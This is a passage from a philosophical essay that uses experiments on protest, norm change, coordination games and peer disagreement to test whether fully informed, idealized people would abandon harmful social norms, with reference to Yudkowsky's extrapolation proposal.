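In Hong Kong, learning that more people planned to protest than they had expected made some students less likely to protest. The city's democrats used to march every July 1 against the rule of the Chinese Communist Party. A week before the 2016 march, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and how many of the other participants they thought did. About 17 percent planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told two-thirds of the students this figure, and two weeks after the march they asked all the students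 whether they had gone. 1,234 students completed all three surveys.

Most of them had guessed too low, at about 8 percent on average, and the true figure was more than twice that. Learning the true figure raised their estimate of how many students would actually go, and it lowered their own attendance. Other students had guessed too high, at about 36 percent on average. Learning the true figure lowered their estimate of the turnout and raised their own attendance.

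Cantoni and colleagues call this strategic substitution, meaning that one person's participation takes the place of another's. Most recent models of protest assume strategic complementarity, in which each person who joins makes others keener to join, and they count Granovetter's riot model among these. They found signs of three reasons for substitution in Hong Kong. Someone who wants a large march may leave the effort to others once enough of them are going. The students also expected a larger march to carry a greater risk of a violent crackdown, though they thought it more likely to succeed. And going to a small march shows more commitment, which matters to people with radical friends. Among students who marched, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they expected had friends with more extreme views.

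The experiment doesn't directly test the argument for idealization, because the students learned about plans rather than private attitudes. But it exposes a gap in premise 3. Suppose Anna learns that 160 of the 200 members dislike formal dress. She no longer has a reason to praise the rule, but now she has a reason to let one of the other 159 complain about it at the next meeting. If all 160 reason this way, nobody complains. They might still answer honestly if someone asked them, because that takes less effort than starting a campaign. Disclosure could therefore end the falsification but leave the rule in place.

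Cantoni and his co-authors don't claim that all protests work like this. They connect their finding to Hong Kong's long-running movement and the basic freedoms the city's government then protected. They expect complementarity to be more common in a single protest that will either bring down a dictator or end in defeat.

Had they compared only the averages of the two groups, the students who stayed home would partly have canceled out those who came out, and the information might have seemed to have no effect. The main climate results are averages of that kind, so they could understate the effect on participants who had underestimated the consensus. The share of those participants ranged from 48 percent in Indonesia to 70 percent in Germany, so between 30 and 52 percent in each country had guessed about right or too high.

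### Hostile views

The hidden opinions discussed so far are ones that most readers would be glad to see in the open. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) studied a hostile opinion and found that learning it was widespread made it easier for people to express. Ross and Wang describe the same process on a national scale in their account of the American presidential election.

In this case, some people expressed hostility more freely, which is a change in behavior. They may have been just as hostile before. If so, the finding supports the view that disclosure removes a reason for silence, and counts only against the hope that disclosure always leads to improvement. Suppose that 70 members of a group of 100 privately dislike newcomers, but each believes that only 20 do and stays polite. Learning the true figure would weaken the norm of politeness, just as it weakened the norm against women's work.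 An idealization that only disclosed attitudes would count all 70 as hostile. Any improvement would have to come from other things that idealized people know, such as what the newcomers are like.

Disclosure may also silence people. Geiger and her co-authors expected that climate skeptics who learned how few they were might become less willing to speak, but their samples included too few skeptics to test this. If that happens, a poll could reduce preference falsification in the majority while causing it in the minority.

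### From one statistic to full information

Unlike an idealized person, who knows what others think, the people in these experiments saw only a number that they could doubt, and many did. In a small follow-up to the climate survey, Geiger and her co-authors told Brazilians that 88 percent of their compatriots accept a human role in climate change, then asked for a new estimate. Those who accept that role themselves guessed 73 percent on average, compared with 64 percent among similar people who had not seen the figure. Seeing it therefore closed only about 40 percent of the gap between the uninformed guess and the truth. In Riyadh, men who had seen that nearly everyone in their session supported women working still guessed, months later, that only 57 percent of their neighbors did. The neighbors included people unlike the young men in the hotel, so 57 percent may be closer to the truth than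 it looks, but it is still well below any level of support the researchers found in their surveys.

Full information would completely correct people's beliefs about the group, and the Saudi results suggest that the size of the correction matters. Men whose beliefs had further to move were more likely to sign their wives up, by about 7 percentage points for each standard deviation of correction. The experiments therefore probably understate the effect of complete and trusted information, so a small effect in an experiment is weak evidence that an idealized person would not change. The same reasoning applies to the unwelcome results. If a doubtful figure kept some students in Hong Kong from protesting, there is no reason to think that a certain one would have led them to protest.

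Full information also covers much more than one percentage. A husband in Riyadh would know which of his neighbors support women's work, how strongly they feel, and whether the opponents would do more than complain. He would also know whether his wife wants a job. Some of these facts would make him more willing to act and others would not, so nobody can predict his choice just by scaling up the effect of learning the percentage.

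The short follow-up periods are less of a problem than they appear. The climate survey took about six minutes, and the other experiments followed people for between two weeks and six months. A longer study would show whether the effects last but be a worse guide to isolated extrapolation. Once some wives in a neighborhood have taken jobs, the experiment becomes a small norm cascade, in which neighbors respond to what they see as well as to what they learned in the hotel.

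A more serious gap is the lack of evidence about how disclosure affects people's own attitudes. Schroeder and Prentice asked students again about their own comfort with drinking, and it had hardly changed. But students' ratings of the average student's comfort fell about as much after the discussion of personal decisions as after the lesson on pluralistic ignorance, so we can't tell from the experiment how attitudes change once disclosure has corrected a belief. In Saudi Arabia the corrected belief lasted for months, but nobody asked the men for their own opinion again. Researchers could fill this gap at moderate cost. Suppose that 10 percent of opponents would change their answer when asked again without disclosure, and 20 percent would with it. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 400 opponents. Because only 13 percent of the men were opposed, the study would need a sample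 of roughly 3,000, six times the number who came to the hotel.

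## Is it enough that each person knows what the others think?

Whether people act on a disclosure may depend on whether they receive it privately or together. Suppose the secretary of the dining society writes to each of the 200 members that 160 of them dislike formal dress. Every member now knows the figure, but Anna doesn't know whether anyone else got a letter. The figure is mutual knowledge, which means that everyone knows it but may not know that the others do. If the secretary instead reads out the figure at dinner, Anna knows it, knows that Ben across the table heard it, and knows that Ben saw her hear it. It is then common knowledge, because everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

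In a case with only Anna and Ben, who both dislike the rule, each gains one unit if they both come in ordinary clothes, loses two by doing so alone, and gains nothing by wearing evening dress. Anna should therefore risk ordinary clothes only if she thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that Ben will too. She knows from the secretary's letter that Ben dislikes the rule. But if Ben got no letter, he still thinks that she likes it, and he will wear evening dress. If she thinks there is an even chance that he got one, she can't put the chance of his joining her above one half, so she wears evening dress. Ben, who also got a letter, reasons the same way about her, so both wear evening dress even though each knows that the other dislikes the rule.

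David Lewis analyzed common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). On his account, a convention is a regularity that each person prefers to follow as long as the others do, such as driving on the left. People can rely on one another to follow it only if each person has reason to expect the others to conform, and reason to think the others expect her to conform.

Adding more levels of mutual knowledge doesn't produce the same result. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), one of two players, call her Anna, learns that a risky joint action would benefit them both, and her computer automatically sends a message to the other player, Ben. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Suppose each message has a one-in-ten chance of being lost.

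1. If Ben receives nothing, he wears evening dress, because he has no reason to think that Anna dislikes the rule.
2. If Anna's computer sends its first message and hears nothing back, either that message went astray (a 10 percent chance) or it arrived and Ben's confirmation went astray (9 percent). The chance that Ben received nothing is therefore 10 out of 19, or about 53 percent. He will join her with a probability of 47 percent at most, so she wears evening dress.
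3. If Ben's computer confirms the first message and hears nothing more, the same sum gives a 53 percent chance that his confirmation never reached Anna. She would then be wearing evening dress, so he does too.

The same step applies after any number of messages, so even if 50 get through, Anna and Ben should behave as though none had. Rubinstein doubted that real people would be so cautious after a long exchange, and few people would reason through so many steps. But the argument for idealization assumes people who reason perfectly, and they would follow every step.

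Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies are powerful because each person present can see that the others are watching too. In his 2025 book on common knowledge, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*, the psychologist Steven Pinker discusses the child who calls out that the emperor has no clothes. The child tells the crowd nothing they can't already see, but now each person knows that the others have noticed. Openly breaking a norm may have the same effect, but a private letter to every member of the group would not.

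### A soap opera over a loudspeaker

In a 2013 experiment published in 2019, the political scientist Eric Arias tried to separate public from private information in San Bartolomé Quialana, a small indigenous town in southern Mexico. Working with UNESCO, he used a 57-minute audio soap opera opposing violence against women. Its script presented the rejection of violence as the townspeople's opinion, so listeners heard a claim about their neighbors' views as well as a moral message.

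The town's loudspeaker broadcast the program, but hills kept the sound from reaching some homes. Arias invited randomly chosen households within range to listen together in a cafeteria. He gave the program on CD to randomly chosen households out of range, and his team hinted that it was an exclusive preview so that people wouldn't think their neighbors had it too.

Over the next few days he surveyed 340 people in 200 households. The CD had no detectable effect. People invited to the cafeteria were about 20 percentage points more likely than those who had received the CD to sign a petition for a support group on violence against women. They also thought the community took such violence more seriously, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But they were more pessimistic about whether violence would decline, perhaps because the broadcast also made clear how common it was.

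Households were not randomly assigned to live within range of the loudspeaker. Those in the two areas were similar in the ways that Arias could check, but they may have differed in their views about violence. Only about a quarter of the invited households came to the cafeteria, although others could listen at home. People within range could also talk about the program afterwards, and these discussions may have caused part of the effect. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that publicity matters than that it matters because it creates common knowledge.

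### Two stable outcomes

A defender of idealization can stipulate common knowledge. Communication in a thought experiment can be perfect, so the extrapolator can suppose that each idealized person knows what all the others think, what they know, and what they know about her. This is a stronger assumption than that of an accurate poll, but it doesn't require anyone to model a cascade.

Even so, common knowledge only makes coordination possible. Once Anna and Ben have both heard the figure at dinner, they might both come in ordinary clothes next time, and neither would then gain by changing alone. They might also both come in evening dress. If each expects the other to do so, each would lose two units by dressing differently.

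Granovetter's stalled crowd, with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, also has two stable outcomes, even if everyone's threshold is common knowledge. In one, only the person with a threshold of 0 riots. In the other, all 100 people riot, and nobody has a reason to stop, because each sees 99 others rioting and no threshold is higher than 99. A perfect reasoner could list both outcomes but couldn't deduce from the thresholds which would occur.

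The two people with threshold 2 could set off the whole crowd by agreeing to start together. But they need that agreement, or some event that leads each to expect the other to act, and a complete list of thresholds contains neither.

Ideally rational people might pick whichever outcome is better for all of them. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten took roughly this view in 1988, but in 1995 Harsanyi proposed a theory that considers the risk of each choice instead. The two views give opposite answers for Anna and Ben, because ordinary clothes are better for both but evening dress is safer for anyone unsure of the other. The 1988 view wouldn't help with the crowd either, because a person's threshold shows when she would join a riot but not whether she would be glad of one.

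### Twelve people who all wanted to change

In *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, Duffy and Lafky (2021) tested whether real groups get stuck in this way. Their subjects were 288 students at the University of California, Irvine, in 24 groups of 12. In each round, every student chose between two options, here called old and new. At first all 12 members of a group preferred the old option, and then one after another they came to prefer the new one. A student earned a set amount multiplied by the share of the group, herself included, who made the same choice. Her preferred option was the one with the larger amount, $9. The amount for the other option was $3 in the groups with low pressure to conform and $6.43 in the groups with high pressure.

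In a high-pressure group where all 12 members have come to prefer the new choice but still make the old one, each earns $6.43. Anyone who switched alone would earn 75 cents (a twelfth of $9), but if they all switched together, each would earn $9.

The payoff rule also determines when a group can stay openly divided. Suppose five members of a high-pressure group prefer the new choice and make it. Each earns $3.75 but could earn $4.29 by going back to the majority, so the division can't last. With six, it can, because each earns $4.50 and would get only $3.75 by going back. Once seven prefer the new choice and make it, the other five do better to join them. Under low pressure, the division can last once four make the new choice, and the rest do better to join once nine do.

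Each group of 12 students played two games of 20 rounds. In half of the groups, exactly one member's preference changed in each round from the second onward, so everyone preferred the new choice by round 13. In the other half, there was a 75 percent chance of a change in each round. The researchers read the rules aloud and began only when every student had answered questions about them correctly. Students knew their own preference and saw how many people had made each choice, but they weren't told how many preferred each option. In the groups where one preference changed every round, anyone could work that out.

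In the table, "converts" are members who have come to prefer the new choice. The last row covers only the second game and counts a group that never switched as if it had needed 13 converts.

| | Low pressure, known count | Low pressure, uncertain count | High pressure, known count | High pressure, uncertain count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest converts who can sustain the new choice | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
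| Converts needed before the rest should join them | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Groups that changed | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Choices that went against the student's own preference | 9% | 11% | 24% | 31% |
| Average number of converts when a quarter of the group had switched | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 8.7 |

Under high pressure, one group with a known count and one with an uncertain count never switched to the new choice. From round 13, every member of the group with the known count could work out that all 12 preferred the new choice. Nobody had to be mistaken about the others' preferences for the group to keep making the old choice, which it did for the remaining eight rounds, at a cost of about $2.57 per member per round, and again in the second game.

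Among the groups with a known count that did change, those under high pressure started later than those under low pressure but finished much faster. In the second game, high-pressure groups went from a quarter of members having changed to all of them in 1.2 rounds on average, compared with 4 rounds under low pressure. This matters for interpreting sudden moral change, because an observer who saw only the choices might conclude that people had suddenly discovered how many others agreed with them, even though they could have worked that out all along.

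Knowing the exact number of converts made little difference. At any given number, groups that didn't know it changed no later than groups that did. With only six groups of each kind, Duffy and Lafky could easily have missed a moderate effect. The uncertainty was also mild, since a student who knew the 75 percent rule could estimate that there were about nine converts in round 13. Pluralistic ignorance involves much larger errors, all in the same direction. In 2020, David Smerdon, Theo Offerman and Uri Gneezy reported an experiment in which participants didn't know that preferences would reverse halfway through. In that experiment, a bad norm was more likely to last when people were unsure what others preferred and the pressure to conform was strong.

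Still, 22 of the 24 groups did change, although no one could gain in any round by being the first to leave a unanimous choice. Trying the new choice alone cost a high-pressure convert only about 28 cents a round on average, because the researchers paid each student for one randomly chosen round of each game. She could also go back in the next round. Someone who breaks a norm in public usually risks more and can't take it back, so in that respect the experiment probably makes change look easier than it is. On the other hand, the students couldn't talk to one another, whereas people outside a laboratory can arrange to move together.

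### When a poll helps people who already know

Groups got stuck far more often in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020). The 1,020 participants, students in San Diego, formed 54 societies, most with 20 members. In each round, the computer paired people at random and each person chose blue or green. If the two chose differently, each paid a penalty, which was larger the more members of their society had chosen the color that person hadn't. Everyone preferred blue at first, and in each round everyone had some chance of permanently switching to a preference for green.

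The researchers made this process public to rule out pluralistic ignorance. None of the six societies in the basic version changed to green, though by the end nearly everyone preferred it. An early draft, *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2017), described such groups as failing to adapt despite common knowledge that almost all their members would be better off changing.

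Their model explains why. A person who prefers green switches once the share of others who have switched reaches

f = 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b/p

where b is the benefit of choosing the color she prefers, p is the largest possible penalty, and γ is the number of rounds by which she thinks her own switch will bring the general change forward. Someone who thinks it will make no difference has a γ of 0, and in the basic version she switches when 43 percent of the others have. This means that b/p is 0.14. For a person to go first, f must be zero or less, so she has to believe that her example will speed up the change by about six rounds. In another version, the researchers raised the benefit until the figure of 43 percent fell to 30. There, a belief in one and a half rounds is enough. On the distribution of γ that Andreoni and colleagues estimated from their data, about one person in 100 would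 go first in the basic version and more than half would in the other. All six societies with the larger benefit changed.

Full information about attitudes doesn't determine the value of γ. How much Anna's example would hurry the others depends partly on how much each of them expects a further example to hurry the rest, including her. These beliefs are reasonable if everyone's are similar, whether all bold or all cautious.

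People who want a change can also make it harder. In one version, participants chose how heavily to penalize others for a mismatch, and five of the six societies kept blue. The penalties rose over time, even though more and more people preferred green. Andreoni and colleagues found that participants were especially likely to raise penalties after paying a large one themselves, and think these participants wanted to prevent the costs of a transition. A person deciding whether to break a norm may therefore have to fear penalties from people who agree with her, and premise 3 of the argument for idealization doesn't account for this.

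Two other versions left the payoffs unchanged and tried to change what people expected. In one, the society held a poll on the two colors in round 14, when a clear majority should already have preferred green, and five of the six societies changed. In the other, the instructions described how preferences had developed in earlier societies, and four of six changed. The total is nine of 12, although *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' VoxEU column on the version they published in 2021, gives ten. If the poll had made no difference, the probability that all five changes would occur in the societies with a poll, and none in the six basic ones, would be less than 1 percent.

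Oddly, the poll helped people who could already have worked out roughly what it would show. It may have worked as a signal, by giving everyone a moment at which to expect the others to switch. Or it may have informed participants, who may not have worked out how many people preferred green, or may have doubted that the others had. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the difference matters for idealization. If the poll worked by informing people, idealized people would already have had the information and might well have changed without a poll, but they would still need a signal if that was what the poll supplied.

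### Attitudes and choices

This is not a problem for someone who only wants to know what people would value. Anna can think the formal dress rule is a bad one while she follows it, whether or not anyone else thinks so. On this reply, the experiments show that people who agree may fail to act together, but idealized reflection isn't meant to predict how they would act.

To test the reply, suppose that the extrapolator records each person's attitude, such as "this norm is bad", and their choice, such as "I will break it if others do". *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* makes a similar distinction, noting that shared reasons to change need not become coordinated action. In the group of 12 that never changed, everyone has the same attitude, but their choices don't determine the outcome, because 12 people who will each switch if the others do can also stay where they are forever.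 The reply is therefore right that having several stable outcomes doesn't make people's attitudes uncertain.

But it gives up part of the original conclusion, which was that each idealized person ends up openly against the norm. Being openly against a norm is a choice. If the conclusion is only that each person is privately against it, and most of them were from the start, then information about the others added nothing, and reading their attitudes directly would have been enough. Nor does this weaker conclusion show that fully informed people would have dropped the norm.

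The extrapolator can recover some of what is missing by asking about outcomes for the whole group. All 12 members would rather everyone made the new choice than everyone made the old one. This preference is also an attitude, and finding it doesn't require predicting who would move first. An AI system of the kind Yudkowsky proposed could act on it, perhaps just by announcing a date for the change.

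Groups with divided preferences are a harder case. Suppose that seven members of a high-pressure group prefer the new choice and five prefer the old. If each follows their own preference, the seven earn $5.25 each and the five earn $3.75 each. If everyone makes the new choice, the seven earn $9 each and the five earn $6.43. If everyone makes the old choice, the five earn $9 each and the seven earn $6.43. All 12 do better when the group agrees, but they differ on which choice it should make. More information won't settle that, so the extrapolator would need a rule for weighing one person's wishes against another's.

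For some norms, attitude is harder to separate from choice, because both depend on what other people do. Nobody can sensibly call driving on the left bad without considering which side others drive on, since the rule exists mostly to keep everyone on the same side. Dress codes are partly like this, but a rule that permits husbands to beat their wives is not, because each beating does harm however many other husbands do the same. The reply is strongest for norms that people condemn for such reasons, which include many of the norms people have in mind when they speak of moral change.

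The laboratory experiments can't show whether attitudes change as a group moves from one norm to another. Duffy and Lafky created their students' preferences by paying for them, so the rest of the group couldn't alter them. In San Bartolomé Quialana, where people had views of their own, those invited to hear the soap opera together were 16 percentage points more likely than those given the CD to say they would raise a child to see housework as equally the job of men and women. If they meant it, hearing the program in public affected what they valued as well as what they were ready to do, though they may only have been choosing what to say to an interviewer.

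## Why would a fully informed person's values depend on other people's?

Someone who learns that most of her neighbors privately reject a custom may come to reject it too. Their opinions may be evidence that the custom is wrong. Their attitudes may also affect the consequences of keeping or dropping it, since a custom is easier to drop when nobody enforces it. Or she may want to agree with her group. These three reasons are usually mixed in ordinary life, but full information and good reasoning would affect them very differently.

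### What a custom costs

Mariam, a hypothetical mother, lives in a village where families expect a bride to have left school at 14. She thinks the custom is bad. But a woman there can hardly get a house or an income except through a husband, and most families turn down a girl who stayed at school. Suppose the extra schooling itself is worth 3 units to Mariam's daughter and marrying is worth 10. A girl who leaves at 14 is certain to marry, while one who stays has a 20 percent chance. Leaving then has an expected value of 10 units and staying has an expected value of 5, so Mariam takes her daughter out of school. She would keep her there only if a girl who stayed had a better than 70 percent chance of marrying.

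Mariam has made no mistake, and clearer reasoning would not change her decision while the other families keep refusing educated brides. She also can't avoid the decision by suspending judgment. A person can suspend judgment about a claim, but she either performs an action or doesn't (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Disagreement*, 2018). Footbinding and genital cutting may have lasted partly because parents faced similar choices.

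Suppose Mariam now learns that 80 of the 100 families with sons privately dislike the custom. If those families would gladly accept an educated bride, her daughter can probably stay at school and still marry. If they would turn the girl down anyway, because they fear what their own relatives would say, her daughter's prospects are the same as before. Full information would include what the families would do as well as what they think, so an idealized Mariam would know which was true. This knowledge bears on what she wants for her daughter while the custom lasts, but she already thought the custom was bad before she heard the figure and still does.

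For some rules, other people's attitudes also affect whether the rule is worth having. A rule of returning favors does little good if hardly anyone follows it, so a fully informed person might reasonably stop valuing it after learning that few of her neighbors intend to follow it. The custom in Mariam's village is different because each girl who leaves school loses her education no matter how many others leave.

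### Complying and approving

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), includes this dependence on other people. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it on the condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, is that enough others follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough others expect them to follow it. Some people prefer to follow it only if they also believe that those others may punish or reward them. How many others are "enough" varies from person to person.

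To apply the definition, we ask whether someone would still want to follow the rule if she thought others had stopped or no longer expected it of her. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to, but this is not a social norm, because each would wear a coat even if the others didn't.

Mariam's compliance is conditional in this sense. Bicchieri describes a similar case, in which many Muslim women dislike wearing a veil and don't believe women ought to wear one, but each wears it because she thinks enough other people believe she ought to. If those expectations disappeared, she would stop wearing the veil without having changed her mind about it.

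A conditional attitude is a private attitude that would change if the person learned that others held a different one. Mariam's neighbor Salma sincerely approves of the custom, but she would come to disapprove if she learned that most of the village disapproved. Both women follow the custom, and an announcement that most of the village disapproves might lead both to abandon it, so an observer who saw only their conduct could not tell them apart.

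Salma may not know this about herself. Bicchieri imagines a man who tells the truth almost automatically and has never considered what he would do if other people systematically lied. When someone asks him, he realizes that he would start lying too. A reading of Salma's present attitudes would similarly show only that she approves of the custom. To learn that her approval depends on her neighbors' views, the extrapolator would have to work out what she would think if those views were different.

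Not every attitude depends on other people's. Bicchieri cites a 1972 report that all the landlords interviewed in Oregon said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but guessed that only half of other landlords would. If they answered sincerely, they were tolerant even though they believed half their peers were not, so learning the true figure would have given them little reason to change their own view.

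Bicchieri holds that moral norms, unlike social ones, demand an unconditional commitment. She thinks that other people obeying a moral rule, or expecting us to obey it, is not a good reason for us to obey it. She concedes that actual commitments can be more fragile, and gives the testimony of concentration camp survivors and the recollections of SS officers as frightening examples.

Ross and Wang doubt that unconditional norms are common enough to matter much to social science. If someone announced a moral norm that nobody else endorsed, such as a ban on signing documents in green ink, people would think she had misunderstood what morality is. But the ban is baffling mainly because green ink does no harm. A villager who alone opposed the custom could say what it does to girls, and her neighbors would understand her even if they disagreed. A moral attitude may need reasons that others can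 recognize, but that doesn't mean others have to share it.

### Wanting to agree

Whether Salma's attitude would still be conditional after idealization depends on why she wants to agree with the village. Bicchieri gives several motives for following a norm. One is fear of punishment, which is a bad consequence like those Mariam faces. Another is the belief that other people's expectations are legitimate. In Bicchieri's example, a man learns that people who have often lied to him expect him to tell the truth. He would probably think they had no right to expect this and feel no guilt about lying. Once she fully understood what leaving school does to girls, Salma might likewise conclude that her neighbors have no right to expect girls to leave. Her view of their expectations would then follow from her view of the custom.

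Bicchieri also mentions the desire to please, which full information is less likely to remove. Some wishes to conform would fail Brandt's test of vivid exposure to the facts. Salma, for example, may want to conform because she mistakenly thinks that people who disagree with their neighbors end up friendless. But someone could know everything about friendship and still want to share her friends' outlook, and it is hard to say what fact she would be missing.

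Yudkowsky's proposal is based on what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were, so it would treat people differently according to their ideals. A woman would lose the wish to agree if she was ashamed of giving way so easily, but would keep it if she was proud of her loyalty.

Wanting to think as others do is also stranger than wanting to act as they do. Salma can decide to keep her daughter at school because her friends do, but she can't decide that the custom is bad because agreeing with them would be pleasant. Her opinions are more likely to drift toward theirs without her noticing. Idealized reflection excludes this drift if it counts only the changes of mind that she could justify to herself, but may include it if it predicts how she would actually develop with more knowledge and time, as Yudkowsky's remarks about growing up together suggest.

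Even if Salma's wish to agree with her group survives full information, it may not give her a definite answer, because she may belong to more than one group. Ross and Wang say that when a Gambian mother turns against genital cutting, the group whose opinions count for her changes from a local one to a wider one. Fully informed, Salma would know what both the village and her cousins in the city think. If they disagree, her wish doesn't settle which group to follow.

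### With and without conformity

Suppose that idealization removes the wish to agree. Salma then judges the custom by what it does, as Mariam does. She might still use the village's opinions to predict how families would treat an educated bride, but she doesn't need that prediction to decide whether the custom is good. The extrapolator could therefore work out her attitude without telling her what anyone else thinks. This makes isolated extrapolation easier, but it also means that disclosing private attitudes would barely affect the result. That result may also differ from a norm cascade's, because Salma might still approve of the custom after thinking it through for herself, although in a real cascade she would have changed her mind with the rest.

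Idealization could in principle remove people's wish to match others without removing their concern for them. Bicchieri distinguishes following a norm from benevolence with a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. They get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both cheat, but if only one cheats, the cheat gets $4 and the other gets nothing. A benevolent player and a player who follows a norm of cooperation will both cooperate if they expect the other player to. To tell them apart, Bicchieri suggests a version in which the other player chooses second and has to do the opposite of the first, so the first player can only cheat or be cheated. If the cost is not too high, a benevolent player would rather be cheated than cheat, whereas a player who only follows the norm has no reason to prefer being cheated.

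If the wish to agree stays, information about others matters a great deal, but the extrapolator can no longer work out each person's attitude separately. In a village of 100, say 30 people accept the custom and 30 reject it regardless of what anyone else thinks, and the other 40 want to agree with the majority. If the 40 all accept the custom, they are part of a majority of 70, and the same is true if they all reject it. In both cases, everyone can know exactly what everyone else thinks and have no reason to change.

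The students in the laboratory games faced a coordination problem, but their preferences were fixed, so an extrapolator could record what each of them wanted and ignore what they chose. In the village, the values of 40 people are themselves unsettled, and no further information about the others' attitudes will settle them.

The argument for idealization therefore faces a dilemma. Information about others' attitudes makes little difference unless idealized people conform, but if they do, the outcome depends on what everyone else comes to think.

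The dilemma is less serious when firm opinions are common. If 55 of the 100 villagers rejected the custom whatever others thought, the only possible outcome would be that the 40 conformists rejected it too. Joint extrapolation would then simply mean counting the firm opinions and adding the conformists to the larger side. But this requires knowing how many attitudes are conditional, and the disclosure experiments in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere provide little evidence about that because they rarely asked people for their own opinion again.

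### Can other people's opinions be evidence?

Treating other people's opinions as evidence might resolve the dilemma. If Salma's neighbors are likely to be right, their opinions give her a reason to change her mind even if she doesn't want to agree with them.

Philosophers discuss this as peer disagreement, where a peer is someone equally well placed to judge a question. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has special reason to think the other slipped, so each should apparently become about as confident in the other's answer as in her own. On the equal weight view, this holds for peer disagreements in general.

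The example works because there is a correct share. The literature concerns questions that have a correct answer, or at least that the parties can reasonably believe have one, and sets aside matters of taste. On a full-information account of value, any fact about what is good for Salma is a fact about what she would want if she were fully informed. Her neighbors' opinions might help someone guess what she would want, but an extrapolator who can work it out directly doesn't need to guess.

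Suppose, though, that the custom's wrongness doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), Thomas Kelly rejects the equal weight view but agrees that peers' opinions deserve some weight. He imagines a mathematician who has correctly proved a conjecture. She shows the proof to her colleagues one by one, and they all say it is unsound. They are wrong, but she should still become less confident, because she can't be certain that she reasoned well. Kelly adds that as the number of peers grows, their opinions count for more and the original evidence counts for less.

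For real villagers, then, learning that 80 out of 100 people reject the custom might be a good reason to reconsider, because each person has to allow for her own mistakes. Idealization may end that need, but only if she knows that she has reasoned perfectly. Perfect reasoning alone is not enough, since the mathematician's proof was perfect too. The Arbital version of Yudkowsky's proposal, in which people know themselves perfectly, might give her this knowledge, but a version that included only clear reasoning would not.

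In an earlier paper, Kelly had argued that counting an opinion alongside the evidence it rests on counts the same evidence twice. One reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that a forensic expert's opinion that a defendant is guilty adds something to the forensic evidence, since it shows how a skilled person reads that evidence. This is a good reply for a juror, but an idealized Salma would be as skilled as any expert and would already have all the arguments, so she would gain much less from their opinions.

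Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* uses a case about chickens to show that the number of people who agree may add nothing to the evidence. Dawn tells a chicken's sex from the way it moves its head, while millions of other people tell it from the way it struts. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An outsider should think the two answers about equally likely. Once he knows what one person using the strut method thinks, he can predict what all the others will say, so on Barnett's view their shared opinion is no more evidence than one person's.

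Ideal reasoners with the same evidence may be like the millions who watch the strut, in that counting how many of them hold a view adds little evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one attitude to a claim. If it does, all the idealized villagers will agree about the custom, and Salma could have predicted their verdict from her own. If the evidence sometimes allows more than one attitude, the villagers may disagree without any of them having made a mistake, so their disagreement gives Salma little reason to think she has made one.

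The exception is evidence that people can't pass on. In *Quam dilecta*, Peter van Inwagen (1994) wondered how he could go on believing that free will is incompatible with determinism when David Lewis, who understood every argument he could offer, disagreed. Van Inwagen later suggested that a person might have an insight he can't communicate. Richard Feldman replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that the other side may have such an insight too. Suppose two people with equally good eyesight look out at a college lawn. One seems to see the dean standing there, and the other sees nobody. Neither can give the other his experience, but both should become less confident.

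In the village, a woman who left school at 14 knows what that was like, and Mariam's husband may never fully learn it from a description. Her attitude is therefore evidence for him even if he has heard every argument. Feldman's reply implies that the attitude of a woman who left at 14 and is glad she did is evidence too. But he has reason to give far more weight to 20 women who lived under the custom than to 80 people who didn't, so he shouldn't rely on the share of the whole village that rejects it. And if idealization can give him the experience itself, perhaps through the vivid imagining Brandt and Lewis describe, he no longer needs the women's reports either.

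So other people's attitudes could serve as evidence for a fully informed person only where full information leaves out something those people have lived through. Disclosure could still be valuable in those cases, especially if women who left school at 14 have been pretending to be glad of it. Mariam's husband could then learn something from their private attitudes that he could not have learned from the arguments or from what the women said in public. He would learn the most if each woman had formed her attitude separately. If 19 of 20 women had simply adopted the opinion of the twentieth, all 20 attitudes would give him little more evidence than one.

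## Which views would people be told about, those before reflection or those after?

Under the argument for idealization, fully informed people would know everyone's private attitudes, but this could mean the attitudes people hold before reflection or after it. An anonymous survey could find the attitudes Salma's neighbors hold now. The attitudes they would hold after ideal reflection may be quite different.

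Suppose that 70 of Salma's 100 neighbors privately accept the custom of taking girls out of school at 14, and 30 reject it. Of the 70, 45 accept it only because they wrongly believe that long schooling makes women infertile. Salma approves of the custom and wants to agree with the majority. She would keep approving of it if she learned what her neighbors think today, since most of them accept it. But if she were told what they would think once they knew that schooling doesn't cause infertility, she would find 75 against the custom and change her mind.

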